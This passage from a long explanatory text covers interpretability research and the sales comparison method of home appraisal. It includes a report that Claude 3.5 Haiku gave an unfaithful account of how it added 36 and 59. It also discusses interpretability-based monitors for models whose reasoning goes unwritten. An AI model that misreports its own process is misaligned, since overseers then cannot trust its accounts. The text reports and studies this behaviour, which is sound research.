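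Being able to predict the model did not make people more willing to use it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input formula followed its prices no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input formula's prices followed those. People would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. The third experiment measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the model's. Someone who started at $900,000, saw a model price of $1.1 million and settled on $1 million had moved halfway. The researchers again found no significant difference between the two groups.

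The formula badly overpriced the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. It would price the 726-square-foot apartment at $816,000 with one bathroom, but the two extra bathrooms raise the price to $1,516,000. The table compares people who could see the formula with people who could not on how well they corrected the price of such an apartment.

| Experiment | People recruited | What was different | Correction by people who saw the formula |
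|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about the odd layout | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The first two results could be due to information overload, or to people sticking to the model's inflated price after correctly guessing it. Sticking to a guess cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step.

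The researchers could see from the same formula that it put a very high price on each bathroom, so they knew what kind of apartment would expose its weakness. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. Looking for a formula's failures is a different task from using it to price one apartment after another. For people pricing apartments, the researchers suggest warning them about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and showing the formula only on request.

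### Where readable rules stop explaining

A person can follow a rule without knowing why it works or whether it will keep working. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would get less of the treatment that had kept them alive. A doctor who read "asthma lowers the risk" might recognise the problem, but only if they already knew how hospitals treat such patients.

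The CORELS rules do not include a justification either. Seven of the ten test runs produced the list above or an equivalent one. The lists from the other three runs also predicted a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 23-year-old with two prior offences would get opposite predictions from two lists that are both short, readable and about equally accurate. Rudin sees this kind of choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. The choice is less helpful to the 23-year-old, who can follow both lists but find no reason in either to prefer one cutoff to the other.

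Length is the other limit. Lipton argues that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a small neural network. A person may still find it easy to follow one case, since a tree with 1,024 possible endings can reach any of them in ten questions. Rudin suggests explaining loan refusals this way. A model might have hundreds of grounds for refusal, each a short combination such as a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears. An applicant who meets one of them can confirm the refusal without reading the others, but would need to read them all to learn how to get the loan, since any one is enough for a refusal.

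## Recovering the computation of a trained network

The internal steps of a neural network aren't designed to be readable, but anyone who has the network's weights can run it and record each step. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure those steps carry out. If they succeeded with large networks, people could use an accurate black box and still learn how it reached a decision, which would weaken Rudin's case for avoiding black boxes.

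Researchers have made the most progress in recovering the computation of small networks that add numbers on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. An attribution reveals almost nothing about such a sum, because changing either number changes the answer, so both numbers matter in every sum.

### Adding angles and averaging points

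Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to add modulo 59. Many of the networks learned to place the numbers evenly around a circle. With 12 numbers instead of 59, we can follow the arithmetic by hand. Each number a gets a point with coordinates

(cos wa, sin wa)

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, here 30°. So 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°.

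Some of the networks used a procedure that Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a similar network, and that Zhong and colleagues call Clock. It adds the two angles. For 8 + 6 that makes 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 2 sits at 60°. Since the network works with coordinates instead of angles, it relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

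sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the coordinates of 2. The network then scores every possible answer c by how close it lies to that point:

score of c = cos w(a + b − c)

The answer, 2, gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, gets −1. The network outputs the number with the highest score.

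Clock has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that controls how much information moves from one part of the input to another. When the researchers fixed the attention to always weight both numbers equally, the networks still learned to add, but many used a different procedure, called Pizza.

Pizza first averages the two points. For 8 and 6, the average is (−0.75, −0.43), at 210°, halfway between them. For 1 + 1, which also equals 2, the average is at 30°. These two averages lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it, and the average of every other pair that adds up to 2 is also on that line. Doubling 30° gives 60°, and so does doubling 210° after subtracting a full turn. The network therefore has to determine which line the average is on, like finding which pair of opposite pizza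 slices contains a piece of pepperoni.

The average lies closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart, and this shrinks all the scores:

score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The table shows the score for the correct answer, 2, in four sums.

| Sum | Difference between the numbers | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
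| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the two points are exactly opposite, so their average is at the centre and every possible answer scores 0. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause a similar problem. The trained networks reduced it by using several circles with the numbers in a different order on each, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the correct answer for 32.8% of sums, and three circles together gave it for 91.4%.

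Pizza also needs a way to double an angle without multiplying. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough, and networks can easily compute those. The first coordinate of the doubled point is roughly

|cos wa + cos wb|/2 − |sin wa + sin wb|/2

and the second comes from the same formula after subtracting 45° from both angles. For 8 + 6 this gives (0.32, 0.61), which lies at about 63°. That is not quite 60°, but 2 is still the nearest number.

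Real Pizza networks do something more elaborate than this. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the middle layer doubles the angle by running it on every possible input, which left open how it does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that each unit in the layer computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Adding the rectangles approximates an integral:

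∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c)

where s is w(a + b)/2 and φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is Clock's score, apart from the factor of ⅔. The shrinking factor from Pizza's formula multiplies the whole integral, so the units don't have to compute it separately.

### Telling the two apart

A trained Clock network and a trained Pizza network both answer every sum correctly, so comparing their answers cannot distinguish them. The two house programs were easier to tell apart, because one more house was enough. To tell the networks apart, Zhong and colleagues had to look at the scores behind the answers and at how those scores respond to small changes inside the network.

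Pizza's score for the correct answer should depend on the difference between the two numbers, while Clock's should not. To test this, the researchers measured how much the score varied among pairs with the same difference and divided that by how much it varied among all pairs. A ratio near 0 means that the difference accounts for almost all the variation. The ratio was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network.

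The researchers also used gradients. Pizza works from the average of the two points, so moving the point for 8 slightly has the same effect on a score as moving the point for 6 in the same direction. In Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. For 8 + 6, Clock's score for 2 rises fastest when the point for 8 moves in the direction of 240° and the point for 6 in the direction of 180°. On a measure that equals 100% when the two directions always match, the Pizza network scored 99.4% and the Clock network 33.4%. The gradients helped to identify each network's computation only because the researchers already had two candidate procedures and knew what gradients each would produce.

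When the researchers kept only one circle of the Pizza network, Pizza's formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores. Clock's formula still accounted for about 75%, although the network was not running Clock. A researcher who had not thought of Pizza might have taken the 75% as decent confirmation of Clock and the rest as noise.

The scores are not always this distinct. Yip and colleagues found that some supposed Pizza networks produce scores closer to Clock's formula because they use extra circles to compensate for the sums that Pizza handles badly. This compensation partly hides the dependence on the difference.

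Whether a network learned Clock or Pizza depended on its design. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Some networks in between may combine the two. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left to analyze in detail later. So even for clock addition, one of the most studied tasks in the field, a network may compute the answer in a way nobody has described.

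### Which description counts as the computation

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza, though they look different, carry out the same more abstract computation. That computation resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 8 + 6 = 14. Dividing 14 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer on a 12-hour clock must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing 14 by 4 also leaves 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number on both lists.

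This exact method needs a clock size that splits into factors, as 12 does into 3 and 4, but 59 is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use an approximate version. Each circle gives high scores to the numbers that lie near the correct answer on that circle, and since the circles arrange the numbers differently, only the correct answer scores high on all of them. Suppose the correct answer is 2 on a 12-hour clock. On the ordinary clock circle, 2 scores 1 and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. On another circle, where consecutive numbers are 150° apart, 2 scores 1 again, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. When the network adds the two circles' scores, the correct answer has a total of 2, and the next highest total is 1, for 0 and 4.

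The researchers examined Clock and Pizza transformers and simpler networks, with one to four layers, and found this pattern in all of them. Replacing the units' activity with fitted waves usually preserved the networks' accuracy. The researchers also proved that a network needs only a small number of circles, growing with the logarithm of the clock size, to keep the correct answer well ahead of the others. When the clock size was not prime, as with 66, the networks tended to use circles that matched its factors.

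This doesn't refute the earlier work. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to a standard method for searching a network of connected points, which programmers can write with different data structures. The machine code will differ although the method is the same. Each of the following descriptions of a Pizza network can be correct, and they help with different questions:

| Description | What someone can work out from it |
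|---|---|
| It adds modulo 59 | The answer to any sum |
| It combines scores from several circles | Why too few circles would leave the runners-up close behind |
| It averages the points and doubles the angle | Which sums get weak scores |
| Its units add up rectangles under a curve | What a particular unit contributes |

The top row describes what the network achieves but not how. An engineer worried about errors would want the third row, because the second also covers Clock, which has no trouble with opposite numbers. It would be odd to call any one row "the" computation, but anyone who claims to have explained a network should specify which row they mean. Otherwise, "the network uses Clock" and "the network uses the approximate remainder method" can sound like rival findings even though they are compatible.

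Yip and colleagues suggest measuring how much a description explains by how much work it takes to check the network's behaviour with its help. Running all 3,481 sums modulo 59 shows exactly what the network does, but they count this as no understanding. Using the rectangles, they could put a useful limit on the middle layer's error without trying every pair of numbers, with work proportional to the number of parameters.

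### Many explanations of one small network

Descriptions at different levels can all be true, but several contradictory explanations at the same level are more worrying. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such contradictions in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

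A network could compute whether exactly one of A and B is true in several ways. It could work out "A or B" and "A and B", and answer yes if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answer yes if either is true. These procedures have different intermediate results, so a researcher might expect to find one set or the other inside the network.

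Méloux and colleagues tried every way of deleting parts of the network and found 85 smaller networks, called circuits, that still gave the right answers. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total across all the circuits.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a procedure and looking for units that held its intermediate results. To check a match, they changed an intermediate result in the procedure, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. This test is demanding because the network must respond correctly to interference as well as to ordinary inputs. They tried only two procedures and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

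There must be so many explanations partly because the task is tiny. Two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, apart from the added noise, so many explanations will fit. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn up to four operations at once. But as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

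These results undermine the work on Clock and Pizza less than they might seem to. Zhong and colleagues compared two specific procedures that predicted different scores, and the evidence clearly favoured one of them in each network. Researchers can rule out a particular rival without showing that no other rival would pass.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters if several explanations survive testing. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any of them. A customer like CK, whom EU law entitles to the procedure "actually applied", has more reason to object if the company could have presented thousands of incompatible procedures with equal support. The researchers doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because having one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They have more hope for stricter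 tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

Some methods produce explanations even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the huge number of comparisons. The paper notes that several techniques for studying the inside of networks, like the saliency maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested, can give plausible results for networks with random weights. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test it against.

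### Tracing a language model's steps

A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, so researchers usually simplify the model before they study it. One common approach is to train a transcoder, a substitute for some of the model's layers. It imitates the layers' output using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Texas.

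An attribution graph shows how the active features influenced one another on a single prompt. It starts at the words of the prompt and ends at possible next words, with features in between. Each arrow connects two items and has a number for how strongly the first influenced the second. In the usual version, researchers hold the model's attention fixed while they calculate these numbers, so the graph does not explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

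In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) studied the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. A saliency map could show that "capital" and "Dallas" mattered. The attribution graph also contains features for Texas, a word that isn't in the prompt, between those for Dallas and those for Austin. This suggests that the model takes an intermediate step, which a list of input words could not show.

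The graph for this prompt had 1,182 features. Graphs for short factual prompts have between 600 and 5,000, and an experienced reader may need about two hours to read one. Birardi and Paulo automated part of the work by sorting 458 of the features into eight groups with names such as "Texas" and "Say Austin". To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another. The model switched to the other state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% when they chose features at random.

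This is good evidence that the groups affect the answer in roughly the way their names suggest. It doesn't show that they fully explain the answer, since only 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through the grouped features. The success rate was also lower for some other kinds of fact, falling to 18.9% for the first names of painters. A pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, although the random features had the same advantage.

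The Dallas example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two main parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gives the answer. For instance, if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

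When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method that children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and you carry the 1. The graph showed no such procedure. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. Its account was unfaithful in the sense used earlier, because the method it described, though correct, was not how the model had reached its answer.

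### Influence between parts is not the function that relates them

An attribution graph names many more influences on a model's output than a saliency map does, but it also doesn't fully explain how the model used them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that nobody can calculate a model's output from an attribution graph without going back to the model. The graph records how strongly one part influenced another, but "does not represent the functional relationship" between them. They conclude that explaining an attribution graph, including one of their own, is not the same as explaining the computation.

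The linear formula shows why, since it matched the house program's estimate and gradients at the owner's house but not its price for the mansion. One part of the program multiplies area by grade. If that part were replaced with a weighted sum that had the same value and gradients for the owner's house, a graph that measures influence by gradients would not change. The owner can see from such a graph where area and grade are combined, but not how.

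The 36 + 59 example is more informative than a graph's arrows alone because the researchers also examined which sums activated each feature. They found that one feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. With both the graph and this kind of evidence, a reader may be able to reconstruct part of the function, which would not be possible from the arrows alone.

Bushnaq and colleagues add that gradients can be a poor measure of how strong an influence is. If a model's attention is already almost entirely on one word, the gradient will be close to zero, as it was for floor area in the program that ignored anything above 2,500 square feet.

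Their alternative to transcoders is to take apart the model's own parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Each layer stores these numbers in large tables. The researchers split every table into a sum of very simple tables, each of which detects one pattern in its input and produces one pattern in its output. They aim for a split in which only a few of the simple tables matter for any input, and the rest can be removed, completely or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output.

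That last requirement rules out a decomposition that works as a lookup table, with a separate piece for every sentence in the training data, designed to give exactly the model's output for that sentence. Few pieces would matter at a time, but they would have no connection to how the model works, and they would interfere with one another if several were switched on together. During training, the researchers therefore search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to remove or keep, and penalise the decomposition for any damage that results.

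They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Many of the pieces had recognisable functions. One responded to the opening character of an emoticon, and editing it made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. They describe this result as preliminary and say they chose the case because it looked easy. Ordinary retraining on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The decomposition was also fragile. When a 20-step search looked for the most damaging way to remove pieces labelled unimportant, the model's predictions changed by 0.83 on a scale where 0 means no change, but a 320-step search changed them by 40.2. Some of these pieces must therefore matter when certain combinations are removed.

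The researchers would have to look for the missing functions where the model's arithmetic is not simple addition, and they have begun to study how the pieces interact there. Their early results suggest that the interactions may be simpler than they could have been, but the researchers call these results far from definitive.

### How near a complete account is

Several leading groups no longer treat a complete account of a large model as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long focused on "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" but now prioritizes work that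 could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proven difficult, but that translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Lindsey attributes the change not only to the difficulty of a full account but also to a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by current models, and to the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In the addition example, the model's written account described a method it had not used. If a model writes nothing about some of its steps, only examining its internal activity could reveal them. A partial examination might be enough to catch a particular problem.

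Other researchers still think full understanding is realistic. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field has made plenty of progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the evidence that made networks look hopelessly tangled. In an early image network, almost none of the units in the last layer made sense to people. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that people can now understand most units even in models with trillions of parameters.

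If that holds up, researchers could study the units directly instead of training a substitute such as a transcoder, and would not need to check whether the substitute is faithful. They would still have to find out how the units combine.

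## How an appraiser values a house from comparable sales

When a US lender hires an appraiser to value a house, the appraiser has to report the calculation as well as the value, so nobody needs to reconstruct the calculation afterwards, as researchers try to do with neural networks. Nearly all home appraisers use the sales comparison approach. They choose recent sales of similar houses, called comparables, and adjust each price for differences between that house and the subject, the house they are valuing. Then they combine the adjusted prices into one value.

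Using comparable sales saves the appraiser from pricing everything about a house. If the house and the comparables are all near the same good school, each sale price already includes whatever buyers pay to live near it. The appraiser only needs to price the differences between the house and the comparables.

### Choosing, adjusting and reconciling

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from US lenders, set rules for the appraisals behind those loans. In its policy for the newest report format, Fannie Mae (2025) requires at least three completed sales, which should normally have closed within the past 12 months in the area where likely buyers of the appraised house would also look. The appraiser still has to judge which sales to use, because a nine-month-old sale that needs only a correction for its date may be better than a one-month-old sale that needs several. An appraiser who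 goes outside the area, or uses a dissimilar house because nothing more similar has sold, must explain why.

Fannie Mae's *Appraiser Update* (2026) describes another rule from September 2026. The appraisal report should identify any comparable sale whose most valuable use differs from that of the house being appraised, because a buyer who plans to knock a house down is paying for the land.

The appraiser adjusts the price of each comparable for its differences from the house being valued, adding where the comparable is worse and subtracting where it is better. The amount should reflect what buyers in that market pay for the difference. Fannie Mae's *Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025) says, for example, that it is inappropriate to use a rule of thumb of $20 a square foot when market analysis indicates $100. The document sets no limit on the size of an adjustment.

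The appraiser may also need to correct prices for the terms and date of the sale. If the seller paid the buyer's loan fees, the appraiser subtracts the amount those payments added to the price, which may be less than they cost the seller. Fannie Mae's *Market Condition Adjustments* (2025) notes that date adjustments in the same report can be upward for some sales, downward for others and zero for others. Each adjustment depends on how the market changed between that sale's contract date and the valuation date.

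The adjusted prices rarely agree, so the appraiser has to reconcile them by deciding how much weight to give each. Fannie Mae requires the appraiser to explain why some sales got the most weight, and the value must lie within the range of the adjusted prices. The appraiser also has to describe the data and work behind the adjustments rather than merely state that they were made.

Fannie Mae wrote these adjustment rules for an older report format, and its policy for the new format covers the same topics. The new format became mandatory on 2 November 2026 and replaces a set of separate forms with one report. Lenders with an approved exception may still submit the old format until 19 May 2027, according to *The biggest appraisal change in 15+ years* (2026), a guide from NAMB, a mortgage brokers' association.

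### The owner's house in a grid

Appraisers compare houses in a table called a grid. Suppose an appraiser values the owner's house, which has 3,000 square feet and a quality grade of 5, from three recent sales. The appraiser adjusts for differences at $90 per square foot and $50,000 per grade. Higher grades are better here, whereas ratings on US forms run from Q1, the best, to Q6. Prices and adjustments are in thousands of dollars.

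| Sale | Square feet | Grade | Sale price | Adjustment for area | Adjustment for grade | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 5 | 365 | +45 | 0 | 410 |
| B | 3,000 | 6 | 445 | 0 | −50 | 395 |
| C | 3,000 | 4 | 345 | 0 | +50 | 395 |

Sale A is 500 square feet smaller than the owner's house, so the appraiser adds 0.5 × 90 = 45 to its price. The appraiser subtracts 50 from the price of sale B, which is one grade better than the owner's house, and adds 50 to the price of sale C, which is one grade worse. With equal weights, the value is the average of the adjusted prices, which is 400, or $400,000.

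The general formula is

value = Σᵢ wᵢ × [pᵢ + Σₖ rₖ × (xₖ − xᵢₖ)]

where pᵢ is the price of sale i and wᵢ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The rate for feature k is rₖ, and xₖ and xᵢₖ are the amounts of that feature in the subject and in sale i.

The numbers 90 and 50 were also the house program's Shapley values, but those only divided up the difference in price between the owner's house and the neighbour's. In the grid, 90 is a rate that the appraiser multiplies by a difference in area, and anyone can use it the same way for another house. For the neighbour's house, with 2,000 square feet and a grade of 4, the adjusted prices of the three sales are 270, 255 and 255, which average 260.

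With these three sales, equal weights and the same rates, the grid gives the same price as the adding program for every house, including $640,000 for the mansion of 4,000 square feet and grade 8. A competent appraiser would instead look for sales of other mansions, and might find that their buyers pay much more than $90 for each extra square foot. The rates therefore apply only to similar houses in one market at one time.

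### Objecting to one piece at a time

Researchers who want software to explain its valuations often model it on appraisers. In *Towards Explainable Real Estate Valuation via Evolutionary Algorithms*, Angrick, Bals and colleagues (2021) describe past sales as "witnesses" for an estimate. A person can examine these sales and decide whether to trust the price or whether it perpetuates an old prejudice. With an opaque network, they argue, such a bias could be detected only through statistical analysis of many predictions.

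The grid also contains the rates and the weights, so the owner, the buyer or the lender can object to any part of it and work out what the objection is worth:

| Objection to the grid | Value if it succeeds, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|
| Sale A was between relatives and should not count | 395 |
| Buyers here pay $100 a square foot | 402 |
| Sale B is really grade 5 | 417 |
| Sale A deserves half the weight | 402.5 |

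Someone who knows nothing about houses can see from this that the grade of sale B matters more than a $10 change in the rate for space. They can then go and look at the house.

### Where the sales and the rates come from

The grid does not show why the appraiser chose these three sales. If the appraiser had replaced sale A with the 2,800-square-foot house from the first example, which sold for $382,000, the value would have been about $397,000. *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, by Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, covers 6.5 million appraisals for home purchases in US cities between 2013 and 2017. On average, appraisers reported more than 30 possible comparables and used about four. The data did not include the rejected sales or the reasons for rejecting them, so the study could not test whether the selection was fair.

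The rates are also open to question. Appraisers often find a rate by comparing two sales that differ in only one respect. Sales B and C are the same size but two grades apart, and their prices differ by $100,000, which supports a rate of $50,000 a grade. Adjusting either sale at that rate gives a value of $395,000 for a grade 5 house of 3,000 square feet. Sale A is also grade 5 but has 500 fewer square feet, and it sold for $365,000. The missing space would then be worth $30,000, or $60 a square foot instead of $90.

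At $60, all three adjusted prices are 395. This agreement is not strong support for the lower rate, because anyone free to choose a base price and two rates could have made almost any three sales agree. Two buyers may both have wanted house A and bid it up by $15,000. The appraiser's $90 must have come from other evidence, such as a larger set of sales. The owner cannot see that evidence in the grid, but at least knows to ask for it.

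Sometimes the evidence is a program's output. In April 2026 the Appraisal Standards Board, which writes the US professional standards, adopted guidance on appraisers' responsibilities when they use regression software, automated valuation models or generative AI. If an appraiser took the $90 from a black-box model, neither the appraiser nor the owner could explain it.

### Grids, regression and nearest neighbours

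Regression, a standard statistical method, finds the rates that best fit a set of past sales. It is closely related to the grid. The three sales have an average price of 385, an average area of 2⅚ thousand square feet and an average grade of 5. With equal weights, the whole grid therefore reduces to one line:

value = 385 + 90 × (3 − 2⅚) + 50 × (5 − 5) = 400

An ordinary regression predicts the average price for a house with average features. So if the appraiser took the rates from a regression on these same sales and weighted the sales equally, the grid would give the regression's prediction. Here the rates would be 60 and 50, and the value would be 395.

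If the appraiser made no adjustments, the value would be the plain average of the sale prices, 385. This is a nearest-neighbour estimate, which predicts the price of a house from the prices of the houses most like it. Real adjustment grids combine a few close neighbours with adjustment rates that may come from a much wider set of sales. Colwell, Cannaday and Wu set out the mathematics of these grids in a 1983 paper, and Isakson later proposed a nearest-neighbour technique as an alternative.

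Eriksen and colleagues call the sales comparison approach a matching estimator because it matches the house being appraised with similar houses, so that the features they share cancel out. A regression on a whole city's sales can misestimate a house's value if the data omit something buyers care about, such as a view or a new kitchen. An appraiser who visits the house can look for comparables with the same feature.

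Unequal weights also have a statistical justification. The researchers cite Kerry Vandell, who showed in 1991 that giving more weight to the most similar sales can make the estimate less variable, and Richard Green, who found in 1994 that Vandell's method compares well with alternatives when there are few sales. In the owner's grid, sale A needed an adjustment of 45 and the others needed 50 each. Weighting each sale in inverse proportion to its adjustment would give sale A 36% of the weight and raise the value by only about $400.

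### Appraisals that reach the agreed price

By the time a lender orders an appraisal for a purchase, the buyer and seller have agreed on a price, and the appraiser sees the contract. Lenders base the loan on the lower of the contract price and the appraised value, so if the appraisal is below the price, the buyer may have to find more cash or renegotiate, and the sale may fall through. If the appraisal is at or above the price, the sale can proceed as agreed.

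Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, compared appraisers who knew the contract price with appraisers who did not. They used 8,533 foreclosed houses that Fannie Mae had put up for sale between 2012 and 2015. Fannie Mae, which employed three of the four researchers, hired an appraiser to value each house before listing it. Within six months, a second appraiser, who had the contract, valued the same house for the buyer's mortgage. Nobody had repaired or altered the house in between.

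This table shows how often the figures at each stage were at least as high as the contract price.

| Stage | Appraisers who did not know the price | Appraisers who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the comparables | 68% | 81% |
| Average after adjustments | About half | 82% |
| Final value | 45% | 93% |

Both groups started with comparables that had mostly sold for more than the subject house, because foreclosed houses are often among the cheapest in their neighbourhood. The appraisers who did not know the contract price adjusted for this, and their valuations fell both above and below the price. The appraisers who knew it made adjustments that left the share of comparables above the price almost unchanged, then chose weights that raised most of the remaining low valuations to the contract price. They matched the price exactly for 19% of the houses, compared with 3% for the first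 group.

The second group's values were 5.7% higher on average, or 4.2% higher after the researchers adjusted for the rise in local prices between the two visits. Eriksen and colleagues report a range of 4.2% to 8.3% in the abstract of the published version.

Some of the disagreement had little to do with the contract. The two appraisers gave the same house the same quality rating only 60% of the time and the same condition rating 56% of the time. They recorded different numbers of bedrooms for 9% of the houses. An appraiser who grades every house generously will still make the same adjustments, because the comparables get the generous grades too. Grading the subject and the comparables inconsistently does distort the adjustments, which in the owner's case are $50,000 a grade. When the researchers allowed for differences in how the appraisers described the subject, the gap fell from 4.2%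 to 3.1%.

The two appraisers also worked for different clients, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of knowing the price from the effect of working on a sale that people wanted to complete. Foreclosed houses may be unusual too, but the researchers found nearly the same result in 3.75 million appraisals for purchases of all kinds, where 92% of the values were at or above the contract price.

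### Which step did the work

Eriksen and colleagues examined the weights more closely in a study of 6.5 million appraisals. Their data included failed loan applications, which matters because a low appraisal can stop a sale and would then be missing from records of completed loans. The comparables' average price was at or above the contract price in 70% of cases before adjustments and in 75% after them. The final appraised value was at or above the contract price in 92%.

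When the average adjusted price of the comparable sales was below the contract price, appraisers used unequal weights to raise the valuation to the contract price 69% of the time. When the average was at or above the contract price, they used weights to bring the valuation below it less than 0.5% of the time.

The final value was higher than the average in about 90% of cases where the average was below the contract price, compared with 16% where the average had already reached it. An appraiser might have an innocent reason for choosing a higher value, such as favouring the nearest comparable or the one that needed the least adjustment, or rounding up to the next thousand dollars. Controlling for these explanations and for the habits of individual appraisers barely changed the difference.

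The contract price is itself evidence of a house's value, so a sensible appraiser might take it into account. An appraiser who valued the owner's house at $400,000 and then learned of a contract for $405,000 would have a reason to move part of the way, perhaps to $402,000 or $403,000. If appraisers adjusted this way, many values would still be a little below the contract price. In the data very few are, and 29% match it exactly, which looks much more like aiming for the contract price than treating it as evidence.

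Working relationships made a small difference. Appraisers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to raise a low average to the contract price when the lender, loan officer and real estate broker were all the ones they worked with most often. They were 3.3 points less likely to do so when an independent management company acted as an intermediary between them and the lender.

On average, appraisals were only 0.4% higher than estimates from Fannie Mae's own automated model, even though 46% of the model's estimates were below the contract price, so this doesn't mean that appraisals are wildly inflated. Raising an appraisal by 1% or 2% to match a contract has little effect on the average. But the lender hired the appraiser to find out whether the price was too high, and it can't learn that from a value chosen to match the price.

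### Fitting the comparison to a chosen price

In the owner's grid, the appraiser can reach any price from $395,000 to $410,000 by choosing weights, without breaking the rule about the range. If the contract price is $405,000, giving sale A two thirds of the weight and the other two sales a sixth each produces exactly that value. The appraiser could give the reason that sale A needed the smallest adjustment, which is true, although the difference in adjustments justified only about $400.

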